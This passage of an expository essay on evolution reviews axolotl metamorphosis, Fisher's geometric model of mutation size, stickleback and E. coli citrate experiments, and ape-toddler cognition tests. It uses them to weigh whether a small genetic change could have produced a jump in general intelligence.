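The axolotl, a salamander from the lakes around Mexico City, changes even less as it grows up. It keeps its larval gills and tail fin for life and breeds in that form, while its close relative the tiger salamander goes through metamorphosis and moves onto land. In the nineteenth century, the zoologist Auguste Duméril raised a brood of axolotls in Paris. Most stayed larval, but a few turned into land salamanders.

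The main hidden quantity here is thyroid hormone. In a tiger salamander, the hypothalamus (a part of the brain) signals the pituitary gland, which signals the thyroid gland to release more of the hormone, and the rise starts metamorphosis throughout the body. Crowner, Khatri and colleagues (2019) report in *Rediscovering the Axolotl as a Model for Thyroid Hormone Dependent Development* that the axolotl's level doesn't rise at the age when its relatives transform. The axolotl's tissues still respond if given the hormone.

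In *Effect of thyroid hormone concentration on the transcriptional response underlying induced metamorphosis* (2008), Page, Voss and colleagues gave young axolotls thyroxine, the main form of the hormone, at either 5 or 50 nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre). At the higher dose, the animals had completely lost their gills and tail fins by day 28. At the lower dose, they started later and took about 35 days on average. Of the 463 skin genes whose activity changed substantially at both doses, 457 changed in the same direction. The other six rose at both doses, but then fell again in the animals that were further along. The tenfold difference in dose thus affected when metamorphosis began, but had little effect on what happened next. The cut-off for continuous treatment must be below 5 nanomolar, well under the peak of 28 that other researchers had measured in tiger salamander blood.

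The liability apparently includes the readiness of the tissues as well as the hormone level. *Opposite T3 Response of ACTG1–FOS Subnetwork Differentiate Tailfin Fate* reports that very young axolotls have a thyroxine peak of 20 to 40 nanomolar and still don't metamorphose.

All first-generation hybrids between axolotls and tiger salamanders metamorphose, and backcrosses to laboratory axolotls pointed to a single region of the genome with a major effect on whether the offspring metamorphosed. *Evolutionary genetics of metamorphic failure using wild-caught vs. laboratory axolotls (Ambystoma mexicanum)* (2000) repeated the experiment with wild axolotls from Lake Xochimilco and found no significant association between this region and the failure to metamorphose, though there were signs of a smaller effect. The paper suggested that more than one mutation was involved, and that breeding in laboratories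 might have strengthened the region's effect.

Voss and Smith (2005), in *Evolution of salamander life cycles*, later found that backcross animals with a tiger salamander copy of the region metamorphosed in 99% of cases. Those with two axolotl copies stayed larval 4.5 times as often when the copies came from laboratory stock as when they came from the wild. The wild copies mostly delayed metamorphosis. This suggests how a continuous change could produce an all-or-nothing difference, since an animal that delays metamorphosis long enough never goes through it.

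In *Thyroid hormone responsive QTL and the evolution of paedomorphic salamanders* (2012), Voss, Kump and colleagues crossed axolotls with another larval species and treated the hybrids' young with thyroid hormone. They identified three regions of the genome whose moderate effects on the timing of metamorphosis add together. Salamanders that metamorphosed later also grew larger, so selection could have favoured each delay on its own. As of 2019, researchers hadn't identified the responsible gene in any of the three regions.

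The two species also differ well before metamorphosis. *Microarray analysis of a salamander hopeful monster reveals transcriptional signatures* (Page, Boley and colleagues, 2010) compared the activity of 1,320 genes in larval brains, starting at least two weeks before any tiger salamander began to change shape. Activity differed between the species in 409 of the genes, and 84% of these were more active in tiger salamanders at every age. Some of these differences may be effects of a single early cause, but a block in one late hormonal step wouldn't explain them.

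### Choosing a form and creating one

The switch produces very little of the difference between the forms in any of these species. Insects had wings long before sand crickets existed. Male salmon that survive long enough mature anyway, and a large male gets his extra weight from years of eating at sea. The axolotl's ancestors lived on land as adults, and selection in every generation kept their eyelids, skin and skeletons fit for it. Earlier selection built these developmental programmes, and a small cause now determines which one an animal follows, or how far it follows one.

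Ants provide a harder test, because some of their switches do produce new forms. Arsenault, Bienvenu and colleagues (2026), in *A supergene converts queen-destined larvae into a novel caste in ants*, studied a moss ant in which some queens have no wings. A block of DNA 6.5 million base pairs long is necessary to produce these queens, and one copy is sufficient. They are a new caste, but their bodies are intermediate between those of workers and ordinary queens, and they develop from larvae that were already going to be queens. Similarly, *Bigger Helpers in the Ant Cataglyphis bombycina* reports that in the soldiers of this desert ant, the growth rates of body parts always matched those of either workers or queens.

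A switch can therefore create a new form by changing or recombining existing programmes, so the distinction between choosing a form and creating one isn't perfectly sharp. Still, the new ants stay close to what their species could already grow, and none gained an organ or ability that both older castes lacked.

A large difference between two forms may have a small cause today, but that doesn't mean a small cause could have produced the difference in the first place. This weakens threshold traits as evidence for a jump in general intelligence.

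### How an unused capacity stays in working order

The axolotl normally lives its whole life in water, but one hormone can turn it into a land animal because it retains most of what it needs from ancestors that used the land form. If apes had a similar unused capacity for human-like thought, a small change might have switched it on, which would rescue the claim. But no known ancestor of the apes could have passed on a human-like mind, and natural selection couldn't have prepared one in advance, for the same reasons that it can't build parts for a missing gear.

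Unused capacities also tend to decay. The olm, a cave salamander that has kept its larval form for much longer than the axolotl, responds weakly or not at all to thyroid hormone (Mussies 2026, *Neoteny and Evolutionary Strategy*). The axolotl may also be losing its ability to metamorphose. According to *A spatial transcriptomics comparison of the adult versus metamorphosed axolotl brain*, metamorphosis reduces its lifespan and its ability to regrow lost parts.

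A capacity can last longer if some animals still use it. Fewer than 5% of meadow grasshoppers usually have long wings. But *Phenotypic plasticity, heritability, and genotype-by-environment interactions in an insect dispersal polymorphism* describes years when many long-winged ones appeared high in Germany's Harz mountains. They had probably flown there, because the species has no stable populations in that area. In some ants, only queens and males have ocelli, the three small simple eyes on top of the head. *Latent gene network expression underlies partial re-evolution of a polyphenic trait* (Vasquez-Correa, Arnet and colleagues, 2026) reports that worker larvae still switch on several of the genes for making ocelli, and grow rudimentary ones that disappear before adulthood. Workers in this group of ants have regained ocelli at least three times, but only one of the three eyes each time.

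The parts of a lost ability can also survive because they have other uses. *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits* (Forni, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to Yudkowsky's missing gear. Humans and some other primates can't make vitamin C because a mutation disabled the enzyme for the last step. The genes for the earlier steps still work, since the body needs them for other things, so one working gene might restore the ability. But our distant ancestors could make vitamin C, so this too would be the return of something that selection had already put together.

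When a trait is lost, the other functions of its genes may not preserve all of them. Birds have kept many of the genes that start tooth development, and experimenters have used these genes to make chickens grow simple teeth. The teeth have no enamel or dentine, because the genes for those materials have decayed.

Showing that apes had a dormant capacity for human-like thought would require evidence of an earlier use that kept it in working order. For example, their ancestors might have had abilities that living apes lack, or a few apes might still develop them, like the land salamanders in Duméril's brood. Genes could also provide evidence. In a working gene, selection removes many of the mutations that alter its protein, so these accumulate more slowly than mutations that leave the protein unchanged. *Molecular Tooth Decay* reports a ratio of 0.51 between the two rates for an enamel gene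 in mammals that still use it, and 1.02 where the gene has broken down. A low ratio in the relevant ape genes would show that they still did something useful, but not that they had ever worked together to produce a human-like mind.

Yudkowsky's guess about motivation requires less than this, because everyday problems such as finding food could have preserved the apes' existing brainpower. If he is right, apes with a strong enough incentive to learn should be able to do much more than they do in the wild.

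## Single mutations with large effects

The extra toe in Wright's four-toed guinea pigs depended on several genes, but a mutation he described in 1935 could add digits on its own. He called it Pollex, the Latin word for thumb. Animals with one copy tended to have five digits on each foot, as their distant ancestors did. Animals with two copies died. *The embryology of the guinea pig. II. The polydactylous monster* (Scott, 1938) describes these animals as having clubbed feet with about twice the usual number of digits, very small eyes and no shin bones. Every organ system except the genital and circulatory ones was grossly abnormal.

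*Unusual congenital polydactyly in mini-pigs* distinguishes extra digits that restore ones the species lost during evolution from those caused by disrupted development. One copy of the Pollex mutation seemed to restore lost digits, but Scott concluded that it did not. The mutation halted some development early and altered the relative growth rates of different parts. The disturbance produced a neat five-toed foot when it was mild and killed the animal when it was stronger.

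In *The Material Basis of Evolution* (1940), the geneticist Richard Goldschmidt argued that small mutations could only produce varieties within a species, and that a new species required a jump, or "saltation". He thought most animals born with a drastic mutation would be doomed, but an occasional "hopeful monster" would happen to suit a new way of life. His example was a mutation that fuses the bones of the tail. In a Manx cat it is a deformity, but in an early bird with a long, bony tail it would have spread the tail feathers into a fan and improved flight.

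A hopeful monster also has to breed. A guinea pig with one copy of Pollex could pass it to half of its young by mating with an ordinary animal. But if two carriers mated, a quarter of their young would inherit two copies and die, so the mutation would kill a larger share of young as it became more common. Most biologists rejected Goldschmidt's theory, and they already had a mathematical reason to doubt that large mutations mattered much.

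### Fisher's geometric model

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher compared a well-adapted organism to a microscope that is nearly in focus. A tiny random adjustment to a lens has almost an even chance of sharpening the image, but a large one will almost certainly blur it.

To make this precise, suppose that an organism has $n$ independent traits, each with a best value for its surroundings. Its actual traits are a point in a space with $n$ dimensions, and the best values are another point, the optimum, at a distance $z$. The organism is fitter the closer it is to the optimum. A mutation moves it a distance $r$ in a random direction. If $\theta$ is the angle between that direction and the direction of the optimum, the new distance $z'$ follows from the law of cosines:

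$$z'^2 = z^2 - 2zr\cos\theta + r^2$$

The mutation helps if $z'$ is smaller than $z$, which requires $\cos\theta > r/2z$. The larger the mutation, the more directly it must point at the optimum. If $r$ is more than twice $z$, even a mutation pointing straight at the optimum overshoots and ends up farther away than it started.

With many traits, few mutations point anywhere near the optimum, because most of their effect is sideways. The value of $\cos\theta$ then roughly follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The chance that a mutation helps is therefore

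$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2z}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the share of a bell curve below a given point. *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021) reports that the bell curve is a very good approximation for ten or more traits.

If an organism has 25 traits and is at a distance of 1 from the optimum, a mutation of size 0.1 must exceed a cut-off of 0.1 × √25 / 2 = 0.25 standard deviations to help, and about 40% do. For a mutation of size 1, the cut-off is 2.5 standard deviations, and about 0.6% help. With 100 traits, the chances fall to 31% for the small mutation and about three in ten million for the large one. Fisher concluded that adaptation consists of very small changes.

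### Kimura's and Orr's corrections

Fisher had calculated which mutations would help, but many helpful mutations never spread. A new mutation usually starts in a single individual, which may die young or happen not to pass it on. If the mutation raises fitness by a small fraction $s$, its chance of spreading to the whole population is about $2s$. A mutation with a 1% advantage is therefore lost about 98% of the time, and one with a 0.1% advantage about 99.8% of the time. In 1983 the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that this favours larger mutations, because they bring larger benefits when they help.

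The table shows both effects for the organism with 25 traits. The values in the last column hold if mutations of every size are equally common and a mutation's chance of spreading is proportional to its benefit.

| Size of mutation | Chance that it helps | Relative chance that it helps and spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 71 |
| 0.25 | 27% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 62 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 5 |

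A mutation a quarter as large as the distance to the optimum is about ten times as likely to contribute to adaptation as one a hundredth as large. But small mutations are almost certainly more common in nature, so the real advantage of larger ones is smaller than this.

Orr (1999), in *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*, extended Kimura's analysis of a single step by simulating whole series of steps. Each successful mutation brings the population closer to the optimum, so a mutation that would have helped earlier is more likely to overshoot, and the steps tend to get smaller. The sizes of 50,000 successful mutations in simulated organisms with 25 traits followed a nearly exponential distribution, with many small steps and a few much larger ones. In an exact exponential distribution, the largest tenth of the steps make up a third of their combined size.

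The pattern persisted when Orr made small mutations more common than large ones, and when he stopped the simulations 75%, 90% or 95% of the way to the optimum. But the pattern depends on the optimum being fixed. If the environment changes gradually, the population may never be far from the optimum, in which case large mutations will usually overshoot it. Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014), in *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, found that the sizes of the steps depend largely on how fast the optimum moves compared with how fast the population can adapt.

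Large mutations also help less than their size suggests, because most of the movement is still sideways rather than toward the optimum. In the example with 25 traits, a mutation of size 0.25 that spreads brings the population only about 5% closer to the optimum on average. Even a mutation of size 1, which could cover the entire distance, closes only about a tenth of it in the rare cases where it spreads. Kimura's and Orr's work made large changes to the body more plausible, but a typical one still brings a modest improvement.

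Experiments with microbes support parts of the model. Tenaillon (2014), in *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*, describes experiments on viruses that infect bacteria. Up to 20% of mutations were helpful in very unfit strains, while researchers detected no helpful ones in very fit strains. The formula implies this, since a larger $z$ gives any mutation a better chance of being helpful. In a long-running experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, single mutations that spread raised fitness by up to 10%. Schoustra, Bataillon and colleagues (2009), in *The Properties of Adaptive Walks in Evolving Populations of Fungus*, attribute most of the observed adaptation to a few mutations whose effects varied.

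### Sticklebacks and other large-effect cases

Some of the best natural examples come from threespine sticklebacks, small fish that have moved from the sea into lakes and streams many times since the last ice age. Marine sticklebacks usually have more than 30 bony plates along each side, while many freshwater ones have fewer than ten. David Kingsley's laboratory at Stanford University crossed the two forms and found that one region of the genome accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation in plate number. In 2005 the laboratory traced the effect to the gene *Eda*. Low-plated fish grew extra plates when the researchers gave them an active copy.

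The low-plated version of *Eda* in freshwater sticklebacks first appeared more than two million years ago, and a few marine fish still carry it. When sticklebacks colonise a lake, selection can quickly make this old version common, so a new mutation is usually unnecessary. A large and sudden change in one lake may therefore depend on a variant that has already undergone selection in many others.

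Some lake sticklebacks have also lost their pelvis and the two spines attached to it. Kingsley's group found one region of the genome with a major effect on this trait and four with minor effects. The major region contains *Pitx1*, a gene that several parts of the body need. Disabling it completely kills laboratory animals. The lake fish still have a working gene but have lost a nearby stretch of DNA that switches it on in the developing pelvis. In 2010 the group reported such deletions in nine of 13 populations with a reduced pelvis. When the researchers gave fish the missing DNA together with the gene, the fish grew pelvic structures.

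*Pitx1* shows how a large mutation can avoid the problem Fisher described. His model assumes that every mutation affects every trait, but deleting the pelvic switch leaves most of the body unchanged. At the same distance from the optimum, a mutation of size 1 has a 0.6% chance of helping if it affects 25 traits and about a 6% chance if it affects only 10.

Orr gives several other examples. Maize looks very different from its wild ancestor, teosinte, but as few as five regions of the genome may account for the main differences. One gene, *tb1*, seems to explain the change in how the plant branches. Insects from at least three orders have become resistant to the same class of insecticides through a change to the same single amino acid in one protein. Two monkeyflower species differ by more than seven standard deviations in eight of the 12 floral traits measured, and a few genetic factors produce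 much of the difference.

These cases might just be the conspicuous ones. *The case against simplistic genetic explanations of evolution* compares more than 3,000 measured effects of genome regions in plants and sticklebacks with Orr's predicted distribution, and their sizes match it closely. However, such studies have trouble detecting very small effects, and those with few animals or plants tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. They are therefore better evidence that large steps occur than for any particular estimate of their share. In Kopp and Hermisson's (2009) summary of the theory, most steps do little, but a few large ones account for a significant part of the change.

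### Do large mutations build anything new?

None of the six examples adds a complex new organ. The main stickleback mutations remove bone, Pollex appears to restore lost digits, and the other three adjust something the organism already had: branches in maize, flowers in monkeyflowers and a protein in insects.

New organs are missing from the list partly because of how researchers find the genes behind a difference. They usually cross the two forms, which must be related closely enough to produce fertile young, and most such relatives have the same organs. The eye and the wing originated too long ago to be studied this way, so the absence of new organs from the list is weaker evidence than it seems.

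Even losing a trait can require several genetic changes. Surface-dwelling Mexican tetras have small bones around their eyes that the blind tetras of Pachón cave lack. Lyon, Powers and colleagues (2017), in *Two – three loci control scleral ossicle formation via epistasis*, found that only 19 of 225 second-generation hybrids had lost the bones completely. If a single recessive gene caused the loss, about 56 would have lacked them. The results fit a model in which a fish loses the bones only if it inherits two copies of the cave version of each of two genes. An earlier cross with different surface fish suggested that three genes were involved.

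But some single mutations do add complicated structures. Certain cats have extra toes because of a change to one letter of DNA. According to OMIA's *Polydactyly in Felis catus (domestic cat)*, the change is in a region that controls the gene *Sonic hedgehog*, and mutations there also cause extra digits in mice and humans. Lit Hub's *What Six-Toed Cats Tell Us About Genetic Development* explains that the level of the protein this gene makes helps determine which digit forms, from low levels for a thumb to high levels for a little finger. So a small change in where or how strongly the gene is active can produce another toe, since the embryo already has everything it needs to make one.

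In fruit flies, mutations that disrupt the gene *Ultrabithorax* can replace the two small balancing organs with a second pair of wings. But the extra wings are copies of the first pair and lack proper flight muscles, and the full effect requires a combination of several mutations.

Snails come closer to what Goldschmidt had in mind. In some species, one gene determines whether the shell and body coil to the right or to the left. Snails that coil in opposite directions often have difficulty mating, so a single mutation can help split one species into two. The mutation makes a large change to the whole body, and the reversed snails can survive and reproduce in the wild, but they have no part that their parents lacked.

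Discover Magazine's *The genetics of adaptation, mutations of large effect?* calls Goldschmidt's view untenable and Fisher's too extreme, and the evidence supports both judgements. Single mutations can remove, repeat, enlarge or reverse complex structures, but there is no good example of a mutation that produced one from scratch.

### What this implies for intelligence

A single mutation is therefore unlikely to have given an ape a set of new, well-coordinated mental abilities, because it would have had to change many traits at once, all in nearly the right direction. A mutation that made an existing part of the brain grow for longer is much more plausible. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* uses Orr's theory to examine related proposals that language began with one mutation.

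Early humans may also have been far from their optimum. If some apes took up a way of life in which learning was much more valuable than before, large mutations would have had a better chance of helping. In the example with 25 traits, a mutation of size 1 has a 0.6% chance of helping when the distance to the optimum is 1, and a 31% chance when the distance is 5. The largest steps would then probably have come early, followed by smaller ones. This is nearly the opposite of a threshold effect, in which the early components do little and the last one produces a large jump.

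Mutations with large effects also have to compete with the many small genetic differences already in a population. *When should adaptation arise from a polygenic response* models a population whose optimum suddenly shifts. If large mutations arise in the population less than once per generation, their share of the long-term change rises with their supply. But a large mutation generally has to reach a frequency of one half before it can spread through the whole population. If small changes in many genes bring the population to its new optimum before then, selection will tend to remove the large mutation. A trait affected by very many genes can therefore change greatly without any large mutation becoming permanent.

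Nobody knows how many independent traits an ape's brain has, how far it was from an optimum, or whether the optimum stayed still, so the model can't give a probability for human evolution. The model also measures a mutation by how much it changes the organism's traits, which may be a poor guide to how much it changes what the organism can do. Fisher's argument makes a sudden redesign of the brain improbable, but a small change could still have large consequences if the effects of several abilities multiply, or if knowledge starts to accumulate once learning is slightly more reliable.

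## Bacteria that learned to eat citrate

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain, and they were still evolving more than 30 years later. Each population lives in a flask of weak glucose solution. Every day a researcher moves a hundredth of the liquid into fresh solution, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold (about 6.6 doublings) and use up the glucose. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample of each population, which it can later thaw and restart.

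The solution also contains citrate, about twelve molecules for every molecule of glucose. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, trace this to a 1950 recipe, whose designers added a lot of citrate because it made penicillin deadlier in a procedure for isolating certain mutants. Later laboratories kept the recipe although they no longer needed the citrate. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, a trait microbiologists use to help identify the species. So the bacteria in all twelve flasks lived for about 15 years with a large supply of food they couldn't eat.

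Then, at about 33,000 generations, one population became several times larger. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) reports that bacteria able to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen then made up most of the population, and that the first ones, which grew on it only weakly, had appeared by generation 31,500. This surprised Lenski and his students, according to National Geographic's *The Birth of the New, The Rewiring of the Old*. In more than a century of laboratory work on *E. coli*, such bacteria had been reported only once before, in 1982.

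### A silent gene gets a new switch

*E. coli* already has the enzymes to break down citrate, because the cell makes citrate as an intermediate product when it extracts energy from other food. It also has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell. But the promoter of *citT*, the stretch of DNA that switches the gene on, doesn't work when oxygen is present, so the bacteria use the protein only when they ferment citrate without oxygen. A nearby gene, *rnk*, has a promoter that works in oxygen.

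In the successful lineage, a mutation duplicated a segment of 2,933 DNA letters that includes *citT*. The two copies were side by side, which put one copy of *citT* behind the *rnk* promoter. The cell could now make the transporter when oxygen was present.

Blount and his colleagues checked this by attaching each promoter to genes that make bacteria glow. With oxygen present, the original *citT* promoter produced no light, the *rnk* promoter produced plenty, and the new arrangement produced small bursts. They also inserted the new arrangement into a related bacterium that couldn't grow on citrate, and this enabled it to do so. All 13 descendants they isolated from a citrate user that had lost the ability to grow on citrate had also lost the extra DNA.

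The new ability was very weak at first. After using up their glucose, the engineered bacteria took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate, longer than the 24 hours between transfers in Lenski's experiment. They then grew briefly and erratically, and their advantage over otherwise identical bacteria was only 1.0%.

One problem is that for each citrate the transporter brings in, it expels a smaller molecule, such as succinate, that the cell could have used as food. Blount and colleagues found that later citrate users had more copies of the new arrangement, up to nine in a row, and that giving a bacterium many copies made it grow strongly on citrate at once. They therefore attributed the population's growth to the extra copies. Leon and colleagues instead attribute it to a mutation that activates *dctA*, a gene for a second transporter that brings the succinate back in. The bacteria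 have continued to improve since, but they are still poorly adapted to growing on citrate. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, found that many cells die in cultures of citrate users.

### Restarting evolution from frozen samples

The long wait had two obvious explanations. The necessary mutation might be extremely rare, in which case it could have happened at any time. Or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had accumulated. In a study published in 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations by thawing bacteria from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again.

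Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, reports that no citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 clones (bacteria isolated from the frozen samples) dating from the first 15,000 generations. If the ancestor produced visible citrate users at a rate above about 3.6 per ten trillion cells, the chance of seeing none would have been less than 5%. In all, the researchers restarted evolution from 270 clones and obtained 17 citrate-using mutants from 13 of them, all from generation 20,000 or later.

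By then the population had split into three branches that coexisted in the same flask. In the branch that later produced the citrate users, 8 of 37 clones evolved the ability again, compared with 4 of 152 in the other two branches. Blount and his colleagues inferred that at least two earlier mutations had helped, one before the three branches separated and another within the successful branch. They called this preparatory stage potentiation. The duplication that first made the ability visible was actualisation, and the later improvements were refinement.

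A potentiating mutation could make the final mutation more likely to occur, or more effective once it occurs. The evidence mostly supports the second explanation. When researchers gave many copies of the new arrangement to the ancestor and to a bacterium from the successful branch, the ancestor grew slowly and erratically on citrate, while the other bacterium grew quickly.

The final mutation also didn't have to be that particular duplication. Of 19 citrate users that arose in the restarted populations, eight had similar duplications, but no two had the same boundaries. In six others, a mobile piece of DNA with its own promoter had inserted next to *citT*. In one, a large stretch of the chromosome had flipped, which put *citT* behind another promoter. Most of these bacteria grew better on citrate than the first citrate users in the original experiment.

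### What the earlier mutations did

Leon and colleagues found that potentiation was less orderly than the gradual assembly of a machine that lacked only *citT*. They inserted a single copy of the new arrangement into the ancestor and into 23 clones from later in the population's history, then measured how well each competed in the usual solution. In the ancestor, the change seemed to bring an advantage of about 1.0%, close to the smallest difference they could detect. In the bacteria where the duplication arose, the advantage was 2.2%. But the change was harmful in 11 of the 23 clones, and in five of these it reduced fitness by more than 20%. In two of the worst cases they examined, it greatly lengthened the delay before the bacteria began to grow.

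Some of the population's earlier adaptation to glucose had therefore made the last step worse, and later mutations had to repair the damage. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues, 2015) identified the best-known of these mutations, which are in *gltA*, the gene for the enzyme that makes citrate inside the cell. They spread because they improved growth on acetate, which some bacteria in the flask released as waste and others ate, and not because they helped the bacteria eat citrate. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* adds that access to citrate had been harmful before this adaptation to acetate, which seems to have made it slightly beneficial.

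The step already gave an advantage of about 1% at the start of the experiment, but the ancestor's descendants didn't take it then. Leon and colleagues attribute this to competition. *E. coli* in these flasks reproduce without sex, so helpful mutations in different cells can't come together in one descendant, and their carriers compete instead. If bacteria with a 1% advantage double 1.01 times while their rivals double once, they need about 2,000 generations to go from one cell in a million to half the population, compared with about 200 for bacteria with a 10% advantage. Early in the experiment, when large improvements to growth on glucose were still common, weak citrate users would almost certainly have died out. Once those improvements had become rarer, a lineage with a small advantage could last long enough to acquire refining mutations.

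This does not necessarily conflict with the results from the restarted populations, in which the ancestor produced no citrate users, because those experiments could detect only bacteria that grew visibly on citrate. The ancestor may have produced the same duplications with an effect too weak to see.

### Citrate users in a few weeks

In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) argued that Lenski's procedure caused the long wait. In some flasks, citrate was the only food, and the bacteria slowly starved for weeks until a mutant began to multiply. In others, the researchers supplied enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations, then left the bacteria with only citrate for the rest of the week before moving them to fresh solution.

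They obtained 46 independent citrate users, some after as few as 12 generations. When they used the same citrate concentration as Lenski, citrate users evolved within nine weeks in 15 of 16 flasks of K-12, a common laboratory strain, and in 6 of 12 flasks of Lenski's ancestral strain. Bacteria without the *citT* gene never evolved the ability. The mutants they sequenced had the same kinds of change as Lenski's, with extra copies of *citT* and a new promoter in front of it.

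Starving bacteria hardly divide, so the twelve generations took a few weeks, which is still a tiny fraction of 15 years. Van Hofwegen and colleagues report that their first citrate users took four to seven days to start growing in fresh citrate solution. Daily transfers would dilute such bacteria a hundredfold repeatedly before they benefited much from the citrate, whereas a week between transfers left them the remaining food to themselves.

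Lenski's strain also has a small deletion that prevents it from switching on *dctA*, so it needs an extra mutation to recover its succinate. In the nine-week experiments, it produced only weak citrate users. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, a more recent paper from the same side of the dispute, points out that K-12 doesn't need this mutation. The number of steps to the same ability therefore depends on the strain.

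Blount and Lenski answered in a blog post, which Sandwalk's *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016) quotes at length. They accepted the experiments but rejected the interpretation. They pointed out that in their own 2008 work, they had already produced citrate users within weeks by spreading the right bacteria on plates with little food except citrate. They added that the long-term experiment was never meant to evolve this ability quickly, and that faster results under other conditions didn't change how rarely it evolved under theirs.

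The two sides also disagreed about whether the bacteria had gained any "new genetic information". The 2016 paper concluded that they had not, because the only change was in when existing genes were active. One of its authors, Scott Minnich, is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. Blount and Lenski compared this conclusion to denying that a new book contains new information because all its words are old. This part of the dispute is mostly about definitions, since both sides agree that the transporter already existed and that the bacteria gained a food source.

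Both sides are largely right about the waiting time. Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed that tens of thousands of generations of preparation were unnecessary under strong selection for growth on citrate. They also suggested that chance alone could explain Lenski's wait, since about one cell in 10<sup>14</sup> would acquire both the *citT* and *dctA* changes, and the experiment had gone through roughly that many cells. Chance alone doesn't explain why late clones produced citrate users much more readily than early ones under the same conditions. The population's history mattered under daily transfers, when a weak citrate user had to compete for glucose almost all the time, but much less when citrate was the only food left. A similar change in what selection favored may have occurred among human ancestors.

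### How much was already there

Jagdish, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Probing the Deep Genetic Basis of a Novel Trait in Escherichia coli*, tried to count the existing genes that the new ability depends on. They took nearly 4,000 strains of *E. coli*, each missing a different nonessential gene, and gave each strain many copies of the new *citT* arrangement. Of these, 111 strains still failed to grow on citrate. Of the genes missing from these strains, about a third belong to the cell's core metabolism, and more than a fifth make proteins associated with the cell membrane, including transporters. For many of the rest, the connection with citrate is unclear. The screen was preliminary, and it couldn't test genes that *E. coli* needs to survive, so the full number is probably larger.

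Deleting any one of these genes abolishes growth on citrate, so by that test each is as important as *citT*. The new promoter arrangement stands out only because it came last. Before then, growth on citrate was like a product of many factors with one at zero. Selection had kept the other parts working because the cell needed them for glucose, for acetate or for life without oxygen. A single missing component can produce a large jump only if the other parts already work, and this case shows that this can happen.

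This case differs from the axolotl's metamorphosis because no earlier *E. coli* is known to have had the complete ability and lost it. But the bacteria could already carry citrate into the cell and digest it, and had lacked only the means to do both in oxygen. The new step was small, and its effect was large mainly because the solution contained uneaten citrate. The same duplication would have been useless in a solution without citrate.

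### Would anyone have seen it coming?

A researcher who measured only population size would have had almost no warning of the large increase. Glucose limited the population's size for more than 30,000 generations, and the first citrate users ate so little citrate that the size barely changed after they appeared. The large increase came about 1,500 generations after the first known citrate user, or a little over seven months of daily transfers. For most of that time, the whole branch that included the citrate users made up less than 5% of the population, so measurements of average fitness wouldn't have revealed much either.

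A direct test for growth on citrate could have found the weak users during those seven months. Restarting evolution from samples could have shown that the population had become more likely to evolve citrate use by generation 20,000, almost five years of transfers before the first citrate user appeared. But the restarts would have required trillions of cells, and someone would have had to suspect that citrate use was worth testing.

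The other eleven populations had the same ancestor and the same daily supply of citrate, but Jagdish and colleagues report that none of them had evolved the ability after more than 70,000 generations. Anyone who read the recipe in 1988 could have worked out that the flasks held about twelve times as much carbon in citrate as in glucose, so a bacterium able to eat citrate would have a great deal to gain. But they could not have predicted from the recipe when this ability would evolve, or in which flask.

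## How wide the human-chimpanzee gap is, and how fast it opened

Claims about how much general intelligence rose in our lineage depend mostly on comparing people with living apes, because nobody can test human ancestors the way Lenski's laboratory can thaw and test bacteria from before and after a change. The usual comparison is between achievements, such as algebra or the Moon landings, which reflect both what one person can work out and what many generations have learned. Psychologists have tried to measure individual ability separately by giving apes and very young children the same tests.

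### The same tests for apes and toddlers

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports tests of 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes were between 3 and 21 years old and lived in sanctuaries and a care centre. All the participants did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. Ten tasks tested skills with objects, such as tracking a reward while its hiding place moved or using a stick to reach something. The other six tested social skills, such as following someone's gaze or copying their solution to a problem.

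| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Locating a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Tracking a reward as its hiding place moves | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Understanding cues to a hidden reward | 84% | 63% | 65% |
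| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and that children use these skills to acquire most of their other skills. They call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis. A general increase in every mental ability should have put the children ahead on both kinds of task. If the hypothesis is right, the original change was fairly narrow, and much of its effect came later, through learning.

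But each average depends heavily on one task. Without the stick task, which consisted of a single trial, the physical scores would be about 73% for children and 67% for chimpanzees. Without the copying task, the social scores would be about 69% and 49%. The apes may also have scored low on copying partly because they preferred other methods. *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) describes apes trying to get a reward out of a tube by biting it and trying to break it, while children copied the experimenter.

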